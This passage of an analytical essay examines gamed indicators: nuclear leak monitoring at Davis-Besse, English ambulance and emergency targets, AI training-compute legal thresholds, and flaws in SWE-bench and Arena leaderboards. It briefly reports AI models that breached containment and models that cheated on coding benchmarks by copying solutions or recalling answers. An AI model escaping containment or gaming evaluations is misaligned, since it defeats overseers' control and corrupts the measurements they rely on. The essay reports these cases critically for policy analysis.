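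NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* found that the indicator for leaks was green the whole time it was in use. The indicator is green up to half the leakage that a plant's licence allows, so the threshold at Davis-Besse was 0.5 gallons a minute from unidentified sources. Leakage there had been between 0.1 and 0.3 gallons a minute since May 1999, compared with a normal level below 0.1. But tests had shown that a leaking nozzle could corrode steel by about four inches a year even when the leak was too small to measure directly, so the hole could grow while the indicator was green.

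Leakage at Davis-Besse had reached 0.8 gallons a minute before the new system began. The task force notes that this would have been a white result and would have led to an extra inspection. However, that peak came mainly from a change to the pipework elsewhere in the plant, so a different leak would have been the main reason for the inspection.

The indicators did not cover other signs. Workers had to clean boric acid off the air coolers 17 times between November 1998 and May 1999, and 11 more times by February 2002. The radiation monitors' filters, which normally lasted a month, sometimes clogged within a day. A laboratory found fine rust particles in them and suggested a very small steam leak as the source. Staff also found boric acid on the reactor lid during three successive refuelling shutdowns.

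Some of the plant's responses made these signs less visible without stopping the leak. For example, staff moved the points where the monitors sampled the air, which reduced the clogging but may also have made the monitors worse at detecting leaks. The effect resembles gaming, although there is no indication that staff did this to improve a score.

Inspections were supposed to catch what the indicators missed. NRC inspectors knew about most of the signs, but nobody put them together. The senior inspector at the plant learned of the deposits on the lid in spring 2000 but did not follow up or tell his supervisor. Another inspector thought, mistakenly in the task force's view, that the new system did not cover some of the signs. Regional managers were also paying more attention to plants already under increased oversight.

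The NRC had some warning that its indicators might not single out a plant like Davis-Besse, which it had classed as average. Before introducing the indicators, it compared them with its earlier judgements of 17 reactors. The indicators could generally separate the best from the worst, but were less effective for average performers.

According to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*, the task force made 51 recommendations on inspections, staff training and leak monitoring, and senior managers endorsed all but two. The task force also wanted the NRC to improve the leakage indicator and consider a new one for leaks that operators had found but not repaired. The NRC was not satisfied that the plant's owner had fixed its organisational problems until 2009. In August 2025, the NRC's indicator pages still listed the leakage thresholds as 50 and 100 percent of the licensed limit, so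 finding smaller leaks still depends largely on other monitoring and inspections.

### England's ambulance and emergency targets

England's system put more pressure on individual managers. From 2001 the government published star ratings for NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and ambulance services. Each rating was a single score based on about 50 kinds of targets, with a few key ones mattering most. Managers of low-rated trusts risked public shaming and dismissal. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) calls this system "targets and terror".

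Since 1996, ambulance services had been required to reach 75 percent of immediately life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, yet in 1999–2000 some services reached only 40 percent. After this became a key target for the star ratings, the worst service reached nearly 70 percent in 2002–03. Hospital emergency departments had to admit, discharge or transfer patients within four hours. In 2002, 23 percent of patients stayed longer than that, but by the second quarter of 2004 only 5.3 percent did, even though more people were using the departments.

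Bevan and Hood then looked for evidence that organisations had improved the numbers by other means. An official investigation had found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them below eight minutes. Services also differed on when to start the clock, and the share of emergency calls they classed as life-threatening ranged from less than 10 percent to more than 50 percent. There were also strong allegations that some services had moved ambulance stations from the countryside to towns, where ambulances could reach more patients within eight minutes. Moving stations does shorten waits in towns, but it lengthens them in the countryside.

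Some hospitals gamed their waiting-time targets by bringing in extra staff and cancelling operations while the government was measuring their performance. Others kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of treating them within four hours, which kept those ambulances from answering other calls. A separate target required hospitals to find a bed within 12 hours for patients who needed admission. Some met it by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds.

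In 2004–05, hospitals reported that 96 percent of patients had spent less than four hours in emergency departments, but only 77 percent of surveyed patients said they had. Patients may misremember how long they waited, so gaming may not explain the whole gap. The survey figure had risen from 69 percent two years earlier, which suggests that waits did become shorter, even if hospitals exaggerated how short they were.

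The most serious harm was to patients whose appointments the target did not cover. One large hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments. According to staff records, 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result.

Bevan and Hood could not estimate how much of the overall improvement was real, because nobody systematically audited the data. The studies they cite found gaming in 7 to 33 percent of the organisations examined. They also argue that gaming can spread, because honest managers who see others rewarded for manipulated figures learn that honest reporting puts them at a disadvantage.

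### What a spike at a threshold can reveal

Gaming often leaves a trace in the distribution of results. In an invented example, ambulances have a target of arriving within eight minutes. Without the target, the number arriving in each successive minute should rise and fall smoothly. If crews or clerks change times of just over eight minutes to just under eight, there will be more results than expected just below the threshold and fewer just above it. The expected numbers come from extending the pattern seen at times well away from eight minutes.

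| Response time | Expected calls | Recorded calls | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 7 minutes | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 7 to 8 minutes | 90 | 140 | +50 |
| 8 to 9 minutes | 80 | 30 | −50 |
| 9 to 10 minutes | 70 | 70 | 0 |

The excess before eight minutes matches the shortfall after it, which suggests that about 50 calls moved across the threshold. The table doesn't show how they moved. Ambulance crews have little reason to arrive at seven minutes and fifty seconds rather than at six minutes, so a sharp spike points to altered records. In an emergency department, by contrast, staff can see that a patient has waited three and a half hours and treat them sooner. The resulting spike reflects a real change in care, although other patients may wait longer.

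Emergency departments developed a spike in departures just before the four-hour mark. In hospital records, the share of patients leaving in the last 20 minutes before that mark rose from 4.7 percent in 2003 to 8.4 percent in 2006, and from 7.4 to 17.3 percent among elderly patients. Bevan and Hood cite Locker and Mason's *Analysis of the distribution of time that patients spend in emergency departments* (2005) for an early finding that departures peaked at four hours, but they describe this peak as much less dramatic than the one in ambulance times.

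Spikes can also have innocent causes. Staff who write down times from memory tend to round them, and some treatment steps may take a fixed amount of time. Straight Statistics' *Whiling away the hours in A&E* describes a second spike in the national figures for 2007–08, at zero minutes, which came from patients admitted immediately and from faulty data. Rounding alone would not easily explain the differences between hospitals. Some treated most patients well before the deadline and had no late rush, whereas others discharged or admitted a substantial share in the last ten minutes. A spike that appeared only after the target did, or that moved when the threshold moved, would be stronger evidence that the target caused it.

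Deaths provide another check, because doctors cannot schedule them to meet a target. The healthcare data company CHKS (2016) counted more than 300 emergency department deaths recorded in the 239th minute after arrival and fewer than 25 in the 241st. So many patients are very unlikely to have died just before the deadline by chance. Staff may have entered false times, or recorded when the body left the department, which they could control.

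The absence of a spike does not rule out gaming. If a hospital keeps patients in ambulances and starts the clock late, their recorded waits all get shorter, and the distribution can remain smooth. The same is true if an ambulance service classifies difficult calls as less urgent. Detecting these methods requires comparison with independent data, such as patient surveys.

### Did the four-hour target save lives?

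The most important evidence in the target's favour comes from the same spike. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023) uses a method economists call bunching. It estimates what the distribution near the threshold would have been without the policy by extrapolating from the part that the threshold should not affect. The difference between this estimate and the actual distribution is the effect of the policy.

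"Saving Lives by Tying Hands" estimates that England's four-hour target for emergency departments shortened affected patients' stays by 21 minutes. The target also led doctors to treat patients more intensively and admit more of them to hospital. Admission ends the measured wait, so some of these patients may have been admitted because of the target rather than their condition. Yet the study also estimates that mortality fell by 14 percent.

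Either the shorter waits or the extra care could have saved these patients. To find out which, the economists compared groups of patients who differed in how ill they were and how crowded their hospital was. Mortality fell most in the groups whose waits had shortened most, but not in those with the largest increases in admissions. Writing for VoxEU, they acknowledge that this comparison doesn't prove that shorter waits saved lives, but they think it strongly suggests it.

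The estimates depend on how well the method predicts what would have happened without the target. False departure times would make the 21-minute estimate too high. They would not prevent any deaths, but they could affect the mortality estimate if they changed which patients were recorded on each side of the threshold.

Other research also links long waits to deaths but does not settle how much the target helped. Scimex's *When emergency department wait times exceed 5 hours, more people die* reports on a study of five million English hospital admissions between 2016 and 2018. Patients who waited more than five hours had higher 30-day death rates, with about one extra death for every 82 patients who waited six to eight hours for a bed. The study was observational, so differences between the patients could explain part of the result. Australia began introducing its own four-hour rule in 2009.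 Open Forum describes a study of 16 hospitals there that found less overcrowding but did not clearly show whether fewer patients died within 30 days.

Bevan later defended the English system, arguing in *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?* (BMJ, 2009) that the targets had brought real improvements in care. This is consistent with his earlier work with Hood, which showed that gaming was widespread but not that it accounted for all of the reported improvement. Hospitals can falsify some waiting times and shorten others, and patients benefit from the shorter waits even if the published figures become less accurate.

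### The two systems in 2025 and 2026

The NRC still uses its coloured indicators. Since January 2025, an indicator that counts prolonged failures of emergency facilities and equipment has replaced the one for warning sirens, because plants are moving to a national system that sends alerts by other means. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise the oversight process as part of a wider reform, with final rules due by November 2026.

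Most reactors are in the best category, which limits how well the grades distinguish between them. GlobalSpec's *Annual performance rankings released for US nuclear power plants* lists 87 of 93 reactors in that category for 2022 and the other six in the next one down. Nearly all plants may be safe, but the results would probably be similar if the indicators missed important problems, as they did at Davis-Besse.

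England redesigned its ambulance targets in 2017. As Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service* explains, the target for the most urgent calls fell from eight minutes to seven, and the clock now stops when the right vehicle arrives. The new target also applies to the average response time, so changing one record from 8 minutes 10 seconds to 7 minutes 50 seconds barely improves the result. Under the old rule, the same change turned a failure into a success.

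The four-hour target has survived in a weaker form. The government originally required hospitals to meet it for 98 percent of patients and later lowered this to 95 percent. The Strategy Unit's *Waiting Times and Attendance Durations at English Accident and Emergency Departments* (2019) describes how reported performance worsened in the following years. By 2022 NHS England planned to abolish the target. *Long delays to admission in emergency departments cause higher mortality* (Black, 2022) opposed this plan because long waits increase deaths among admitted patients. The 95 percent standard remains, but for March 2026 NHS England asked hospitals to reach only 78 percent.

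The lower figure changes which patients hospitals have a reason to treat quickly. If a fifth of patients need a bed, all of them can wait longer than four hours and the hospital can still reach 78 percent, as long as almost everyone else leaves in time. The English study found that long waits were associated with more deaths among patients who needed a bed.

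## Training compute as a legal indicator of AI capability

The compute used to train an AI model is an input, unlike a hospital's waiting times, which result from how the hospital works. Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York wanted to regulate capability, but compute was easier to count. They all made training compute a trigger for their rules on the most capable general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

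### How to count a model's operations

A floating-point operation is one calculation, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers that a computer stores in a form of scientific notation. The EU's threshold for training compute is a total of 10^25 operations, or ten million billion billion. People often confuse this total with operations per second, which measure a chip's speed. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* notes that the mistake appears even in official documents.

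The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give two ways to estimate the total. One starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the number of seconds they run, H the peak speed of each chip, and U the average share of that speed they achieve. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, so 10,000 of them running at 50 percent of peak would perform 10^25 operations in about 23 days.

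The other method starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training a model takes about 6 × P × D operations, where P is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable numbers, and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, it processes in training. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters. Meta's Llama 3 405B has 405 billion parameters and processed about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Digital Magazin attributes the same figure to Austria's regulator, RTR.

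Compute appeals to lawmakers partly because companies know roughly how much a model will need before they start training, since they have to reserve chips well in advance. Tests for dangerous abilities can't be run until there is a model to test. Compute also correlates with capability. Kaplan and colleagues showed in 2020 that language models' errors in predicting text fall smoothly as training compute grows. The European Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but considers it the most suitable criterion for now, since nobody can precisely list everything a general-purpose model must be able to do.

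### The rules in Europe

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The model's provider must test it, reduce the risks it poses to society, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. The provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which may be before training ends.

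A company can argue that its model is an exception, but it has to supply the evidence and comply in the meantime. Safeguards are not grounds for an exemption, because the classification concerns what the model could do without them.

A model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations can still fall under these rules. The Commission may designate one on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission should consider: parameters, the size and quality of the training data, compute, the types of input and output, test results, and how many people and businesses use the model. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

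The European Commission appointed the AI Act's scientific panel in June 2026. *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, which the Commission published that November, reports that panel members had contributed to questions for OpenAI and Anthropic about models that breached containment. Counting the operations used to train those models could not have revealed the breaches.

Companies often adapt models that others have built. Under the Commission's guidelines, such a company normally takes on a provider's duties only if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3 405B, this is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model in the high-impact class and a third of 10^23 for other models. The Commission generally starts to treat a model as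 general-purpose at 10^23.

The Commission concedes that few modifications currently use a third of the original model's training compute. Much smaller modifications can still matter. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) examined techniques such as fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) and giving a model tools. Most improved performance on the relevant tests by as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, yet fine-tuning typically used less than 1 percent of the original training compute. A one-third threshold would miss nearly all such changes.

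The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but did not change its compute threshold. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* explains that the amendments mainly postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, and kept the core requirements. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million.

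### The rules in California and New York

American rules set a threshold ten times as high. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California adopted the figure in SB 53, and New York in its RAISE Act. Both states reserve their main duties for companies with large revenues.

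| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Further condition for the main duties | None | Company revenue above $500 million a year | Company revenue above $500 million a year |
| Start | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

New York amended its law in early 2026 to bring it closer to California's. The version the legislature passed in 2025 had set a $100 million threshold for training cost instead of a revenue threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that the governor vetoed, also set a $100 million cost threshold.

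California's law gives no one the Commission's power to designate a model below the threshold. From 2027, a state department must review the law's definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. The Commission can change the EU threshold itself through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation.

### How better algorithms erode a threshold

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. If efficiency improves threefold a year, matching a model that took 10^25 operations to train would take about 3.7 × 10^23 three years later. If it improves sixfold a year, it would take only 4.6 × 10^22, which is below the 10^23 level at which the Commission generally starts to treat a model as general-purpose.

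Meanwhile, the compute used to train leading models doubles about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The table starts from a leading model trained with exactly 10^25 operations and assumes that these trends continue.

| Years later | Same capability, threefold yearly gain | Same capability, sixfold yearly gain | New leading model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
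| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 4.0 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 | 6.4 × 10^26 |

Lawmakers would have to lower the compute threshold every year if they want to regulate a fixed level of danger, such as the ability to help someone make a weapon, but raise it if they want to regulate only the most advanced models. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which suggests raising the threshold. However, a model with a dangerous ability is still dangerous after newer models overtake it.

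The speed of the erosion is uncertain. Hernandez and Brown estimated in 2020 that the compute needed for a given performance in image recognition had halved every 16 months, which is a yearly efficiency gain of about 1.7 times. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) found a halving time of about eight months for language models, or a yearly gain of 2.8 times. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 5 to 14 months, or yearly gains of 5.3 to 1.8 times. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in January 2025 that the yearly gain had risen to about 4 times. A sixfold gain is above all these estimates, but not far above the top of Ho and colleagues' range.

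These averages may overstate how quickly small training runs catch up. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested individual improvements in small models and could explain only a small part of the gain Ho and colleagues estimated. Much of the rest came from methods that save more compute the larger the model is. If small runs gain less, the figures in the table's two middle columns fall too fast, because they were calculated as if the same gains applied to ever smaller runs.

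At least one prominent, capable model falls below the EU's compute threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. A month later, DeepSeek released R1, which it built from V3 with relatively little further training. By DeepSeek's own results, R1 performed about as well in mathematics and programming as o1, then one of OpenAI's best models.

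### Reinforcement learning, inference and distillation

For years, developers improved language models mainly by pre-training larger ones on more text. They now also rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training reinforces the attempts that earn a reward. European and Californian law both count the compute used for reinforcement learning. But an operation used for reinforcement learning may add more or less capability than one used for pre-training, so two models with the same total training compute can differ widely in capability.

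In 2025, the research institute Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August, had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released in February, though OpenAI has not published either figure. GPT-5 still did better on most tests. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI got better returns from doing more reinforcement learning on a smaller model than from repeating GPT-4.5's enormous pre-training. Epoch AI expected the drop in compute to be temporary, because companies would eventually scale up the new methods too.

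Ranking the two models by compute would have placed the weaker one first. This error would not matter under the EU's rule, since both models very probably exceeded 10^25 operations, but a threshold between their compute totals would have covered only the weaker model.

Using more compute for inference, the running of a finished model, can also raise performance. Suppose a model solves a certain problem in 10 percent of attempts and someone can check the answers. With 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one correct solution is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88 percent, with no extra training. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared existing compute rules and found that none attaches an obligation to inference. Inference compute would be hard to count in advance because it depends on what each user asks and how much they are willing to pay.

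In distillation, developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "parent". The Commission's guidelines do not require them to count the operations used to train the parent. If a parent took 5 × 10^25 operations and the student takes 2 × 10^24, the student can stay far below the threshold even if it has much of the parent's ability. Developers do have to count the operations used to generate private training data, including any data they discard. New York's original bill explicitly covered distilled models if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

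### Drift and gaming

A developer that adopts a more efficient method to save money causes ordinary drift, but if it does so to stay below a threshold, it is gaming the indicator. A regulator sees the same model and the same compute figure in either case. The motive matters because a regulator can correct for drift by updating the threshold, while a developer determined to avoid the rules will adapt to the new one.

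*Beyond Training* cites four techniques that Pistillo and Villalobos identified for building a highly capable model while staying below a compute threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand a trained model into a larger one, or use an unusually large amount of compute for inference. All four also have ordinary commercial uses. The Commission's counting rules limit some of them. For example, a developer that starts from existing parameters is supposed to count the compute used to produce them.

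Accounting offers further opportunities:

- The guidelines allow an error margin of 30 percent of the reported figure. A developer that used 1.2 × 10^25 operations could in good faith report 9.5 × 10^24.
- Some developers save memory by discarding intermediate results and calculating them again. This can raise the number of operations from six to eight per parameter and token, but the developer may leave the repeats out. A run of 1.2 × 10^25 operations then counts as 9 × 10^24. The exclusion is reasonable, since the repeats do not make the model more capable.
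- Developers need not count compute used to generate training data that they make public. They could therefore lower their total by publishing the data.

The Commission's guidelines close one loophole by requiring developers to count every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. Many chips work faster at lower precision, and a developer might otherwise count each low-precision operation as half an operation.

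There is no well-documented public case of a company keeping a training run just below a legal threshold, or choosing an accounting method for that purpose. DeepSeek had reasons unrelated to thresholds to limit its compute, including American restrictions on the sale of advanced chips to China, and GPT-5 probably used less compute because OpenAI had found a better way to use it. The largest companies also have little to gain from reducing a total well above the threshold by a few percent. Smaller developers whose models would use close to 10^25 FLOP have the strongest incentive to stay below it.

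Gaming would be hard to detect, however. Clustering just below a threshold exposed altered ambulance times in England, but such a pattern shows up only in a large number of accurate figures. Leading developers train few models a year and rarely publish their compute, and outside estimates can easily be off by 30 percent. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that no existing regime has an independent technical way to verify what developers report. The Commission can now demand information and fine companies, which makes outright lying riskier, but an official would still struggle to challenge a favourable estimate within the permitted margin.

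### Compute as a first filter

Most defenders of compute thresholds accept these weaknesses. Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that compute should serve only as an initial filter to identify models that deserve a closer look. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that only a few companies can train frontier models, and only once or twice a year, so the burden on the rest of the industry is low. A law that uses compute as a filter can leave the judgment of how dangerous a model is to tests that would be too expensive to run on every model.

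A compute threshold used as an initial filter can catch too many models without much harm, because a company can contest the result or pass the tests. Missing a dangerous model is more serious, since it may never be examined closely. The case for using compute as a filter is therefore stronger in the EU than in California, because the Commission can designate models below the threshold, although someone has to notice them first.

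The filter also becomes less selective as compute grows. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, with more new ones each year than the year before. It forecast that a relative threshold covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would instead capture a steadier 14 to 16 models a year. But a relative threshold rises as the largest training runs grow, so it would exempt a model with dangerous abilities once much larger ones had been trained.

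*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) mentions "effective compute", which adjusts the number of operations for algorithmic improvements. If a new method is three times as efficient, 4 × 10^24 operations would count as 1.2 × 10^25. This would correct for drift if regulators could agree on the adjustment, but published estimates of efficiency gains range from less than 2 times to more than 5 times per year, and developers keep their best methods secret. Other proposals would use the results of capability tests, as many companies do in their own safety policies. Those results measure something closer to the danger, but they are available later and give developers a reason to seek low scores.

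In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating companies instead of models. The rules could apply to any company that spends more than a set amount on AI research and development. Such a company could not escape them by distilling a model or moving compute from training to inference, and the rules could cover how it uses unreleased models internally. Accountants already audit company spending, but nobody routinely audits training compute.

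Spending is a proxy too, and companies can reclassify it or divide it among affiliates. A spending limit would also miss a small company that builds a dangerous model cheaply, perhaps by distilling someone else's. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* questioned generic thresholds based on a company's size and recommended combining compute with other measures. California's law combines it with revenue, but a start-up can spend billions before it earns anything. Safe Superintelligence, which a former chief scientist of OpenAI co-founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars without a product to sell. If such a company trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, it would face only California's lighter duties until its revenue passed $500 million.

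## Public benchmarks and leaderboards

Test scores measure capability more directly than training compute does, because they depend on what the finished model can do. But AI companies also have more ways to influence the scores.

A leaderboard ranks models by their scores on a benchmark, or standard test. Companies publish benchmark results when they release a model, and customers or investors who can't test models themselves may rely on those results. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) points out that benchmarks affect research priorities and funding decisions, and that journalists and the AI industry follow one leaderboard, Chatbot Arena, especially closely. A higher rank can therefore be worth money even if users wouldn't notice a difference between the models.

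### What benchmarks claim to measure

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of whether benchmarks measure what their creators claim. The study began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening by a language model left 522. From these, 29 expert reviewers selected 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and answered a standard list of questions about each.

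About 78 percent of the papers defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Only 53 percent offered evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure, and 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. These figures are approximate because reviewers who assessed the same paper agreed only moderately. The study excluded benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

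Reusing existing material can limit what a benchmark score means. AIME, for example, is a mathematics exam that students take without calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model that does well on it may still struggle with larger numbers. Models also do considerably worse on newly written questions like those in GSM8K, a popular set of primary-school word problems, than on the originals. Bean and colleagues consider this a likely sign of contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data.

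One way to check validity is to compare several tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that scores on different mathematics benchmarks should agree more with each other than with scores for other abilities. Contamination can defeat this check too, because a developer that trains a model on many mathematics tests will raise all of those scores together.

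### How SWE-bench works

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can repair real software. Each task comes from a problem that programmers reported and later fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and writes its own change. The benchmark then runs two groups of tests on the result. One group fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed, while the other checks that the change hasn't broken anything else. The model never sees the tests and gets credit only if its change passes all of them.

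Some of the original SWE-bench tasks were vague or had tests that rejected correct repairs. To address this, OpenAI worked with the benchmark's creators on SWE-bench Verified, which appeared in August 2024. Three software engineers examined each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. Companies soon reported their scores on this version with almost every major model release.

In the six months to February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of whether the models or the tasks were limiting the score. The audit covered the 138 tasks that o3, an older OpenAI model, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of the tasks.

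In one case, the tests called a function named "get_annotation", a name the task description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used any other name failed. In another, the description covered one bug, but the tests also covered two others. Tests that required unstated details, as in the first case, affected 35.5 percent of the audited tasks, and tests for unrequested functionality, as in the second, affected 18.8 percent.

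OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. It withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after a second audit, described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated these under a researcher's supervision, and five engineers separately reviewed each task. OpenAI estimated from the two reviews that about 30 percent of the benchmark was broken.

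| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro (public tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks audited closely | 138 that o3 often failed | 286 that a filter had flagged |
| Flawed tasks found | 82 | 200 (agents and researcher) or 249 (engineers) |
| Flawed share of the whole benchmark | At least 16% | 27% or 34% |
| Best score at the time | 80.9% | 80.3% |

The 59.4 percent figure covers only hard tasks in the Verified set, so it does not mean that Verified was twice as bad as Pro. If all 82 flawed tasks were impossible to pass without inside knowledge, a model without that knowledge could score up to about 84 percent. The best models were already close to that limit.

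### Test error, contamination and gaming

Badly written tests cause ordinary measurement error. Overly strict tests make models look worse than they are, while tests that check too little let incomplete repairs pass. But neither flaw alone can explain why the best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, since the tasks stayed the same.

Flawed tests make contamination more valuable. A model that has solved nearly all the sound tasks can still gain points by remembering what the faulty tests require. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in the Verified set that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter that was not explicit in the task description, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. The 31 tasks make up 6.2 percent of the benchmark, about as much as the best score had risen in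 six months. Earlier models may also have solved some of them from memory, so memory may not explain the whole rise.

To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce details of some task descriptions or of the original programmers' fixes. Google's model did so for one task when given only the task's ID number. OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, so it is not a neutral auditor, but it reported the problem in its own model too.

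SWE-bench Pro showed less contamination in OpenAI's checks, but its scores are also hard to explain by skill alone. The engineers judged 34.1 percent of tasks broken, including 9.4 percent whose most common problem was lenient tests. If models could pass only the sound tasks and those with lenient tests, they would score at most about 75 percent. The best models scored 80.3 percent, so they must have guessed, inferred or remembered some requirements that the descriptions left out or got wrong. Some may also have cheated. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

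None of this proves that a company deliberately trained on the answers. Open-source code is a normal part of training data, and Bean and colleagues expect contamination even when developers act in good faith. They also describe a slower effect that doesn't require leaked questions. Researchers keep the methods that raise scores on a popular benchmark and drop the others, until the methods are better suited to the benchmark than to the ability it is meant to measure.

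Companies can also improve a score by changing how they run the test. Reiter (2025) reports that Alejandro Cuadron ran OpenAI's o1 on SWE-bench Verified and got much lower results than OpenAI had published. Reiter concluded that OpenAI had gamed the benchmark by altering the set-up, although he accepted that the changes might be justified. The changes still made comparison with other companies' scores meaningless.

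### Rating models by human votes

Chatbot Arena, later LMArena and now Arena, evaluates models by visitors' votes instead of a fixed set of answers. A visitor types any question, reads replies from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one. The site grew from an academic side project at Berkeley into a company, according to Contrary Research, an investor's research group.

Simply counting wins would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method also used to rank players in sports. Each AI model gets a rating R, and on Arena's scale the chance that A beats B is:

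P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

A computer finds the ratings that best fit all the votes. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64 percent of their contests, and a model rated 17 points above should win about 52 percent. The method assumes that the votes are a fair sample of each model's contests, and that if one model beats a second, it will usually beat any model the second one beats.

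Votes measure what people prefer on a quick reading, which may differ from what is correct or useful. They also depend on the kinds of questions visitors ask. A company that knows those questions can train for them, and some companies see many more than others. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, together received 30 percent.

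The researchers tested the value of Arena data by training versions of a model with different amounts of it. Raising its share of the training mix from zero to 70 percent increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but improved results on other tasks only a little. Arena objected that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, and does not represent its live votes. The gain on Arena could therefore be a different size, but the two rankings usually agree closely, so the data probably helps there too.

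### The best of 27

The most disputed finding of *The Leaderboard Illusion* concerned private testing. Arena let companies enter unreleased models under false names, see the ratings, and publish only the rating they liked. Singh and colleagues found 27 such variants from Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4 in April 2025, and 10 from Google. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, a smaller competitor.

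Choosing the best of many results raises the published score even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose 27 variants have the same true rating, and their measured ratings are normally distributed around it. The chance that all 27 measured ratings fall below a given level is the chance for one variant, raised to the 27th power. The highest rating therefore has an even chance of being more than 1.95 standard errors above the true rating, and on average it is about 2.0 standard errors above.

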